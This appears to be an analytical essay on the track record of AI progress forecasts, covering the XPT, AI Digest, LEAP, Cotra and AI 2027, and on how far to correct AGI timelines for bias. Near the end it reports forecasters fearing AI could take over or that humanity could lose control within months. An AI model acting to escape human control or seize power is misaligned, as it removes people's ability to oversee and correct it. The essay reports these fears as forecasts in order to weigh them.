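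The XPT's participants expected some other technologies to progress faster than they did. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts were much less accurate for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected these to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. So whatever made the participants too slow about AI was probably specific to AI, and readers correcting their timelines can't simply attribute the error to cautious personalities.

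### A crowd that was mostly right about benchmarks

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey for 2025 were much more optimistic about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results Epoch AI reports. Its last column roughly measures delay as the time AI needed to reach the forecast divided by the time the crowd allowed. This measure assumes that scores and public concern rose in a straight line and that revenue grew at a steady percentage rate.

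| Question | Start, as the survey gave it | Median forecast | Result | Share of forecast time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
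| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | roughly 700% |

The middle figure for the five benchmarks is 94%. Applying it to a median of 2050 moves the date less than a year and a half earlier. Revenue gives an answer much closer to the 60% in the opening example. Correcting the crowd's AGI date by its error on public concern would move the date into the 22nd century. Public concern has too little to do with building AGI for that correction to make sense, but a correction based on revenue or Cybench also depends on how relevant they are to building AGI.

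Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from that starting figure, so the outdated number accounts for around two-fifths of the shortfall in dollars. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold during 2025. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning had expected revenue to double or triple.

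A similar problem affected the Cybench forecast. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45% when the survey listed the record as 35%. Adding the crowd's expected 27-point improvement to the correct starting score gives 72%, which halves the error. Some respondents also wrongly thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny, but this was a mistake about publicity rather than AI progress.

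The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Its combined median of 40% was almost exactly right, but only because it fell between a group whose forecasts were too low and one whose forecasts were too high. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and o3's score passed it before 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high.

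The crowd's stated uncertainty is better evidence that it understood benchmarks. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, so as a group these respondents were well calibrated about benchmarks. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it. About a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

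Forecasts about dangerous abilities had a mixed record. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's models would reach a higher level on the company's own risk ratings for cybersecurity, and a 65% chance for acting autonomously. Both happened. The median was only 30% for a higher rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the survey also counts as having happened. Many forecasters had reasoned that AI would struggle to invent a new threat. A model could also meet the standard by helping someone with only basic training, and they underestimated how much it could help. OpenAI had by then replaced its rating system, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected in May 2025 to leave the weapons question unresolved, so its result shouldn't count for much.

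### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with entries due by January 25. The survey covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, according to AI Futures Project. The year-end questions won't resolve before December 31.

The play-money site Manifold has markets on two of the survey's questions. Its traders are a different crowd, so their prices aren't a substitute for the survey's medians. In *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 62% chance to a score of at least 170, with a median of about 172. The index stood at 154 in January and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so they expected slightly faster growth than the trend. In *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the median was just under four months, but traders gave an 18% chance to less than three months and a 5%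 chance to more than seven.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published a separate set of forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on January 14. Her medians were:

- 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR reports by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40
- 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which she thought would mean about 80% on FrontierMath
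- $110 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December
- 2% of Americans naming technology as the most important problem

Within weeks the first of these forecasts looked too low. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from just under five hours for the best model in January. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) put more weight on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Her FrontierMath forecast was also too low, since the best score had reached 94% by September.

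It may never be possible to score the time-horizon forecast properly. METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours, so it might be hard to tell a result of 24 hours from one of 100. The revenue and public concern questions depend on December's revenue and polling. A reader can already say that her forecasts about software and mathematics were too slow, but she doesn't yet know whether the same is true of her forecasts about the economy and public opinion.

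Cotra had also named ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Her August post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviewed them. AI had finished Pokémon games, solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and probably made a simple visual novel. It had also produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, though perhaps not a paper that explained it well enough. It was still doubtful that AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it clearly could not plan a wedding.

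Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. If that means 1.3 to 1.5 times her predicted rate, the same correction would move a 2050 median to between 2042 and 2044. But she doubted that she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities of extreme milestones, such as the full automation of AI research, because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Several people she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were too bullish, so the error in her forecasts did not necessarily apply to theirs.

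### Which questions get answers first

Questions about when something will happen can make unbiased forecasters look too slow. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 milestones a median date ten years away and a 20% chance of happening within four years. After four years, about 20 of the milestones have happened, each in less than 40% of the median time forecast, and the other 80 are still open. Someone who grades only the milestones that have happened will wrongly conclude that progress is more than twice as fast as forecast.

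The remedy is to count the open questions too. The forecasters expected 20 milestones in four years and 20 happened, so they were right. News coverage rarely includes the open questions, because reporters write about an early milestone when AI reaches it but have no particular day to write about one it hasn't reached.

The XPT's Olympiad question has this problem, since it asked for the year AI would win gold and has an answer only because AI won. The three benchmark questions asked for scores, so they would have had answers even if AI progress had stalled. Leaving out the Olympiad question raises the average probability from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts. These figures are still low, so this kind of selection can't explain most of the XPT result.

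It affects Cotra's ten tasks more. In August, a prediction that AI would manage something in 2026 could already have come true, but it could not yet have failed. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage five of the ten tasks by December. With about 60% of the time gone, three successes would have been on schedule if they came evenly through the year. Counting the visual novel and the mathematics as successes gives four. On this count, the evidence for faster progress is one extra task, and whether AI managed it is somewhat debatable. Cotra's estimate also drew on how far AI had got with the tasks it hadn't completed, and her separate forecast about software was more clearly wrong.

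The way benchmarks are chosen also makes fast progress on them more likely. People who build a test want it to be too hard for current models, but not so hard that every model scores zero for a decade, because then it couldn't be used to compare models. Forecasting organisers then pick from the tests that AI companies care about, which are the ones where scores are most likely to rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models saturate evaluations within months, even when those evaluations were intended to stay challenging for years.

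A crowd could allow for this by using the record of earlier benchmarks. If most were solved within two years, that is a good starting point for forecasting the next one, whatever its problems look like. Forecasters who instead judged by how hard the sample questions seemed would repeatedly predict progress that was too slow. Epoch AI found that this was one of the main errors in respondents' explanations of their Cybench forecasts. Several had pointed to the difficulty of the tasks without extending the trend in scores. But this error needn't affect a forecast for AGI, because nobody chose AGI from a list of things that AI was about to do.

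Some kinds of selection make crowds look as though they overestimate AI progress. If a crowd forecasts a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, the actual score can be at most 12 points higher, and in practice less than that because some of the problems are flawed, but it can be much lower. A crowd that expects a benchmark to saturate is therefore mostly at risk of overestimating. Researchers also lose interest in old tests, which is why Metaculus's forecasts for image classification in 2026 look too high even after years of rapid progress in AI. If AI improves faster than METR can write harder tasks for measuring time horizons, nobody will be able to measure the largest underestimates.

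Even so, crowds do tend to underestimate benchmark scores, at least crowds like the XPT's that didn't follow AI closely. But this evidence gives no reason to expect the bias to be a consistent 60%.

### Does last year's error predict next year's?

A correction factor is useful only if it holds in years when nobody has measured it yet. Steinhardt's contests are evidence that it does. Forecasters in the follow-up contest could see how badly the first group had done on MATH, and they still guessed too low. LEAP's panelists had even more warning in 2025, but they underestimated FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

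The forecasters who followed AI most closely, by contrast, have erred in both directions. Cotra somewhat overestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and greatly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. In 2026 she underestimated progress in software and mathematics. The AI Futures Project found that AI had progressed at 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and it lengthened its timelines during 2025. By April 2026 it reported that coding agents had improved faster than its forecasters expected over the previous three to five months. If Cotra or the project had scaled down their 2026 forecasts to correct for their 2025 errors, their forecasts about coding would have been less accurate.

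Forecasters respond to errors, sometimes too strongly. When o3 came out, AI Digest's respondents went from about 30 points too low on FrontierMath to about 10 points too high. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and considered 75% reasonable. The analyst later attributed this overestimate partly to reading too much into o3's sudden jump. Raising the January forecasts to correct for the first group's underestimates in December would have made them worse.

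LEAP's experts gave the 2050 date in April and May 2026, after they had seen AI pass several of their forecasts, and at least some of them had presumably adjusted for this. A reader who now takes 40% off the remaining time may be repeating that adjustment. AI researchers' median survey date for HLMI also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so an error measured in 2022 can't simply be applied to a date given after that revision.

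Broad expert panels have underestimated benchmark progress so often that I think it's reasonable to expect their benchmark forecasts to stay somewhat too low for another year or two. The evidence doesn't support adjusting forecasts up or down when they come from people who build explicit models or spend their days following AI.

### From a wrong score to a wrong date

Even if the bias is real and will last, whether it should change an AGI date depends on its cause. The outdated starting figures for revenue and Cybench would not affect a date decades away, and neither would a mistaken belief that companies would keep their hacking scores private. But if the forecasts were too low because forecasters expected spending on AI to level off, their AGI dates would probably be too late for the same reason. There is some evidence for this, since the XPT's superforecasters badly underestimated spending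 on training runs.

Forecasters who judge tests by how hard they look may or may not make the same mistake about AGI. Those who picture everything a skilled professional does, and doubt that a machine could manage it soon, will also predict AGI too late. But a forecaster who expects AI to master benchmarks quickly from now on, and thinks they measure only a small part of professional work, may predict a late AGI date without making this mistake.

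A correction can also apply to only part of the wait. A panelist might expect AI to need eight years to master today's hardest benchmarks, then 16 more to reach AGI in 2050, because companies have to gather new kinds of data, build robots or rethink how models learn. If the crowd's record shows only that AI masters benchmarks in 60% of the time the crowd expects, the eight years become 4.8, the other 16 stay the same, and the corrected date is late 2046. Correcting the date to 2040 would require the crowd to have overestimated the other 16 years by the same proportion, and nobody has yet collected any evidence about that period.

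Suppose a reader is unsure, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the full correction applies and a 60% chance that none of it does. If AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year in either case, the combined median is about 2045. So a reader who takes the argument fairly seriously would still apply only half of the ten-year correction. The 40% is invented, and a reader persuaded by the record of the most attentive forecasters would choose a lower number.

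Double counting is a risk here too. A reader who has already shortened their timeline because of the FrontierMath scores needs a separate reason to move the experts' date earlier as well, since the experts' surprise came from the same scores.

### Whose timelines to trust

A reader could adopt the timelines of the people with the best short-range records instead of correcting everyone's. The XPT should have been a good place to find those people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either experts or superforecasters towards the other group's long-run views. Since discussion had not settled the disagreement, accuracy on the first questions to resolve might at least have shown which group to believe.

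Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks, including the risk from AI. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

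This result is weaker than it may seem. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about climate, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen, for example, may reveal little about a person's judgement of AI. The participants also differed so little in accuracy that any correlation with their beliefs would have been hard to detect. And the long-run questions were about catastrophe, so we can't tell from them whether more accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner.

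On the four AI outcomes alone, the experts did considerably better than the superforecasters. They also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. A reader who initially trusted both groups equally would combine these into 5%. The four results should increase the reader's trust in the experts relative to the superforecasters, by a factor of nearly three if they count as one piece of evidence and about 65 if they are independent. That raises the combined figure to between 7% and 9%. Favouring the experts can't raise it above 9%, even though both groups' forecasts were too slow.

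The climate questions are a reason to hesitate before going that far. Experts expected cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than superforecasters did, and were further from the truth on both. Experts in a field may expect more progress in it than outsiders do, which would make their forecasts more accurate when the field speeds up and less accurate when it stalls. If so, their better AI forecasts are weaker evidence of insight than they appear.

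Steinhardt's contests don't settle which group to prefer either. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's predictions and Steinhardt's own, which drew on knowledge of machine learning, were among the best calibrated, and that superforecasters at the company Hypermind had the largest errors. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters. The answer seems to depend on the choice of experts, and the contests cover too few benchmarks to show whether the more accurate predictions came from knowledge or luck.

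Individual XPT participants did not beat either an algorithm that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than the trend algorithm, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm.

This result is a good reason to ask forecasters why they depart from a trend, especially when their only reason is a feeling that a task looks hard. Modellers who extend METR's time horizons until they reach AGI need more evidence than this, because the result doesn't show that a trend over a few years of software tasks will continue for decades or lead to AGI. The rule that nothing changes also beat individuals, and applied to AGI it implies that AGI never arrives. That rule and trend extrapolation both did well partly because many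 questions, unlike those about AI benchmarks, were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

AI Digest's 2025 survey gives a more direct comparison, because it recorded each person's timeline and then scored them on AI questions only. On the research-related benchmarks, people who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

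People with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Most results ended up close to the overall median, so neither they nor people with longer timelines had a clear advantage. If AI had progressed much faster or slower than expected in 2025, one group would probably have done better. In a year of roughly expected progress, a tie is about what we should expect whether short timelines are right or wrong. The tie does count against claims that people with short timelines have a special ability to foresee AI progress, or that they have lost touch with reality.

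The survey also had few real sceptics. Only a tenth of respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so the group with "longer" timelines was mostly people who gave dates in the 2030s. We can't learn much about whether to believe someone who says 2060 by comparing people who say 2029 with people who say 2035.

Individual success stories are even less reliable. Three people at the AI Futures Project, which is known for short timelines, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard. But these are the staff who agreed to publish their names with their forecasts, and people who expect to do badly are less likely to agree. Daniel Kokotajlo's 41st place looks better given that he answered before o3 came out and was eighth among the 138 people who did the same.

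Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with careful records of who gets them right. Giving more weight to people with good records can substantially improve a crowd's short-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open problem whether this would improve forecasts decades ahead. Several years of tournaments would at least include periods when AI progress sped up and periods when it slowed down. A forecaster who did well in both would be more convincing than one who had always predicted fast progress.

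The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish between the two groups, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

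## Social-media hype and what crowds forecast

Most people see AI forecasts on social media, where the usual complaint is that they predict progress too fast. Hobbhahn wrote *The next five years* partly to find out whether forecasters shared the excitement on Twitter, but didn't collect any posts to compare. Such a comparison needs a checkable definition of hype. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes Placani's definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and adds that viral posts and influencers' endorsements create hype as well as spread it. By Placani's definition, a forecast is hype if it is more confident, or gives an earlier date, than the evidence available at the time supports.

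Whether a forecast comes true doesn't settle whether it was hype in this sense. In 2024 Aidan McLau publicly gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast had a squared error of 0.36, while a sceptic who said 1% would have had almost none. But another OpenAI system solved one of the problems about eight months after the deadline, decades earlier than most AI researchers had expected. These results don't show whether 60% was reasonable in 2024, because it takes a long list of forecasts to show that someone's confidence is inflated.

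### Why a feed differs from a median

A social-media feed and a crowd forecast can look very different even when both draw on the same people's beliefs. In a made-up example, 1,000 people post a date for AGI, and 50 of them expect it before 2028. If readers share those 50 posts twenty times as often as the others, slightly more than half of the posts in a feed will predict AGI before 2028, although 95% of the people posting expect it later. Those 50 dates would barely affect the median of all 1,000.

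Social-media feeds promote bold forecasts, so comparing the boldest posts with LEAP's median means comparing one group's extremes with another group's middle. LEAP's panel had bold forecasters too, but the median doesn't show them. Most panelists expected the 80% time horizon to be about 3 hours at the end of 2026, while Todd, who was on the panel, forecast 6.

Posts also tend to leave out the details readers would need to check them. In May 2026, METR's time-horizon result for Mythos set off a panic that overwhelmed Twitter, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that the graph people were sharing showed tasks the model completed only half the time, that the tasks were all in software, and that Mythos was not far off trend on a broader index. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast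 as before, so the people who panicked may have been right that something important was happening, but they couldn't have known it from one point on that graph.

### Two lists of claims and two verdicts

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 public predictions about what AI would do by or during 2025. Nine were too ambitious. One user expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, but the best score was 37.2%. Of the other three predictions, one was partly right, Marcus's sceptical forecast was correct, and Taylor's own was too pessimistic about AI. Only McLau's prediction, of the 12, included a probability.

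Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October 2026, after comparing forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd also checked his own forecasts for LEAP. Three results were within his ranges, and the other two were benchmark scores that rose much faster than he expected. He attributes his errors partly to doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the slower one before it.

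Taylor and Todd disagree largely because they collected predictions differently. Taylor looked for notable near-term claims, and acknowledges that people who make them are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd relied heavily on LEAP, in which everyone answered the same questions whether or not they had anything exciting to say. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) takes Taylor's approach further by logging only the "loudest" predictions. By September, one of its five settled forecasts had come true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Five forecasts are too few to support much of a conclusion, but someone who had picked five LEAP medians about mathematics and software would probably have concluded that forecasters always expect too little.

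Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI found that AI Digest's crowd was close on most of its benchmark questions for 2025, and the crowd overestimated one of them. Todd's verdict on the public has some independent support. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. But people don't remember their past expectations very reliably, and nearly half did not say this.

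His choice of questions also matters, because benchmark scores and revenue are both quantities that AI companies work hard to increase, and both grew very quickly in this period. Layoffs offer a partial check on his finding that the wider economy has changed little, as most forecasters expected. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced US job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 cuts from January through October 2026, about one in five. But announced cuts of all kinds were 44% lower than a year earlier, and AI accounted for only 1,265 in October. Employers may also blame AI to avoid admitting that business is bad.

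The lack of economic disruption is strong evidence against the claim about Manus. It is much weaker evidence about timelines, because Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which he thinks has clearly come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world. He finds the lack of disruption puzzling because AI has improved so fast. Someone who expected fast improvement to bring transformation should now doubt that it does, or expect a longer delay between them.

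### How far to discount company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Their forecast times should therefore be multiplied by one to three.

The best-known test is the March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took this to mean code at Anthropic, and concluded about seven months later that it probably wasn't true even there. Daring Fireball saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (March 2026) concluded that Amodei had been wrong mainly in being too facile. If AI was writing about 90% of lines by then, the forecast took two to four times as long as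 he said. Taylor grades it false for 2025 and considers lines of code the wrong measure.

A factor of three matters much more for a long forecast than for a six-month one. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". Multiplying the time he gave by one to three gives a range from 2026 to late 2033. Even late 2033 is more than 16 years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI, so the rule would be important if it held for AGI. But Todd derived it from claims about the near future, and it can take many years to disprove because it allows three times as long. For example, Gizmodo reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. That could come true as late as the end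 of 2027 and still fit the rule.

A commenter on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company leaders' statements are weak evidence because of their incentives, and that readers should prefer forecasters and experts outside the companies. The point about incentives is sound. Suppose a chief executive who needs investors has a 90% chance of promising AGI within three years if it is that close, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A reader who gives short timelines a 30% chance should raise that only to about 33% after hearing the promise. The preference for outsiders is more doubtful, because they were further off than the leaders on many questions over the past 18 months. But the leaders' better record doesn't prove that they knew more, since people who always predict rapid progress will look well informed whenever progress is rapid.

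Sceptics can be overconfident too. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics. When Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". That dismissal could also fairly be called hype, if hype means more confidence than the evidence supports.

### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within three years of its publication in April 2025, the sort of claim people usually call hype. Unlike most posts, it gives many dates and numbers. The table compares some of them with what happened, using the AI Futures Project's own grading of its predictions for 2025 and a later revenue comparison by Todd.

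| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the leading AI company and its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among US companies |
| Highest annualised revenue of any AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

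The scenario's worst prediction was for SWE-bench Verified. The record was 72% when the scenario came out, and by mid-2025 AI had made less than a fifth of the predicted improvement. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research were also behind the scenario, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate of the overall pace of progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%.

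At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed a year after publication happens after about 18 months, and at 90%, after a little over 13. That is a better record than LEAP's experts had on FrontierMath. But the authors graded their own predictions, and many of these, like Todd's, concerned benchmarks and company finances. The scenario's date for AGI was also earlier than its authors' medians, because they described the course of events they thought most likely rather than the date by which they gave AGI even odds. Readers who took 2027 for a median overstated the authors' confidence in that date.

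The fact that *AI 2027* is roughly on pace so far doesn't confirm its ending. In a prediction Taylor collected, Matthew Barnett said the scenario would look about correct "based on vibes" until around 2029. He still expected that US economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year through 2029, and that the share of Americans in work would not halve. For someone with Barnett's views, the first two years going to schedule is no evidence for the ending, because he expected that anyway.

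### Exaggeration, inside information or a slow crowd

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared people who work on AI with the public in *The AI expectations gap*, asking US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll that month. The table also draws on TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* for the question about research and PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) for economic growth.

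| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to carry out a research study by itself by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Median US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The first two rows may make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they count people rather than averaging probabilities. Suppose everyone answers yes when they think an event more likely than not, and people's probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). Average probabilities of 46% for the public and 70% for staff would then produce the 39% and 91% in the table. *AI #191* (thezvi) applies the same distinction to the 58% of staff who expected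 Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. It argues that the share should have been above 95%, even though the discovery itself might be less likely than that, because anyone who thinks it more likely than not should say yes.

The gap has at least three possible explanations: the staff exaggerate, they know something the public doesn't, or the public is slow to notice what is happening. TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic sells AI and that its value depends on what people expect of it. People who expect little from AI also probably don't apply to work there. But IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that staff often use models the company hasn't released. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who co-wrote the report, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

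TecnoAndroid raises a good objection to the inside-information explanation. If better access to AI explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about what AI can do today, yet about a quarter of each said that current AI could already design, conduct and publish a study as well as a qualified professional. They disagreed mostly about how fast AI will improve. But people who have watched several models improve from the inside might reasonably agree with others about the latest model and still see the trend differently. Using AI also seems to matter. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Among staff the figure was 96%, so either use explains only part of the gap or staff use AI far more intensively than other regular users.

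The public's answers aren't uniformly cautious either. Growth of 5.4% would be about two and a half times last year's US growth. But Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model, so many people probably hadn't considered what their answers implied. The public's views can also change quickly. According to NDTV, a September survey of 7,613 adults put the Nobel-level figure at 44%, a rise much too large for sampling error alone to explain. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof that month, which may have contributed.

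The three explanations imply different, checkable results. If insiders exaggerate, results should end up close to the crowd's forecasts. If insiders have inside information, they should beat the crowd on what they can see, such as the next model, but not on hiring at other companies. If the crowd is slow, outsiders without special access should beat it too. Benchmark results fit the third explanation best. Todd forecast better than most of his fellow panelists without working at an AI company, and so did many of the hobbyists and newsletter readers in AI Digest's survey. Claims that AI would soon replace half of office workers look like exaggeration. Outsiders have so little data on the pace of research inside AI companies that inside information is a serious possibility there.

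The crowd and the feed overlap, which weakens this comparison. AI Digest recruited partly through X, so if its crowd and a reader's feed both point to 2030, the reader may be hearing from the same people twice. LEAP recruited in other ways, but its panelists also read the news, and some cited a company leader's public remarks in their forecasts about Millennium problems. When a median forecast moves after a week of excited posts, the change may reflect the posts, the evidence behind them, or both.

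### The rush to shorter timelines

Forecasters reacted publicly to METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, Lifland said he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano, who had doubted that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, now thought AI might take over within six to 12 months.

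These claims are extreme, but the people who made them named a milestone, gave dates and sometimes probabilities, and explained what had changed their minds, so the claims can be wrong without being hype. Short posts lose much of that detail. For instance, the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but Lifland's brief summary of his new median omits that condition. The same phrase can also refer to different forecasts. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

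thezvi thought the updates went in the right direction but criticised them from both sides. Many people were correcting a failure to update months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing a faster pace of development. Others were now going too far, and treating superintelligence in 2027 as what would normally happen instead of as a real possibility. The AI Futures Project's own range of 35% to 65% for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 supports the second criticism, since even its forecasters weren't treating the matter as settled.

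The first criticism follows from conservation of expected evidence. thezvi asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Suppose a reader thought METR was 75% likely to confirm a doubled pace, and would give a Superhuman AI Researcher a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if it did and 15% if it didn't. That reader should have been at about 34% before the report came out, so confirmation should have added only about six points. Someone who jumped from 15% to 40% that week was mostly making an update they should have made earlier. The 40% may still be right, but other people shouldn't treat the whole 25-point jump as a measure of what METR discovered.

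Readers can also overcount the evidence by treating each reaction as independent. Suppose a reader at 30% for short timelines sees three respected forecasters or commentators shorten theirs in one week, and thinks each change is one and a half times as likely if timelines are short as if they are not. The reader would move to 59% by treating the three changes as independent, but only to 39% by treating them as a single piece of evidence. The AI Futures Project, Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel all revised their views after the same report, so the right figure is closer to 39%. It is probably a little higher, because each of them also weighed METR's findings against things they already knew.
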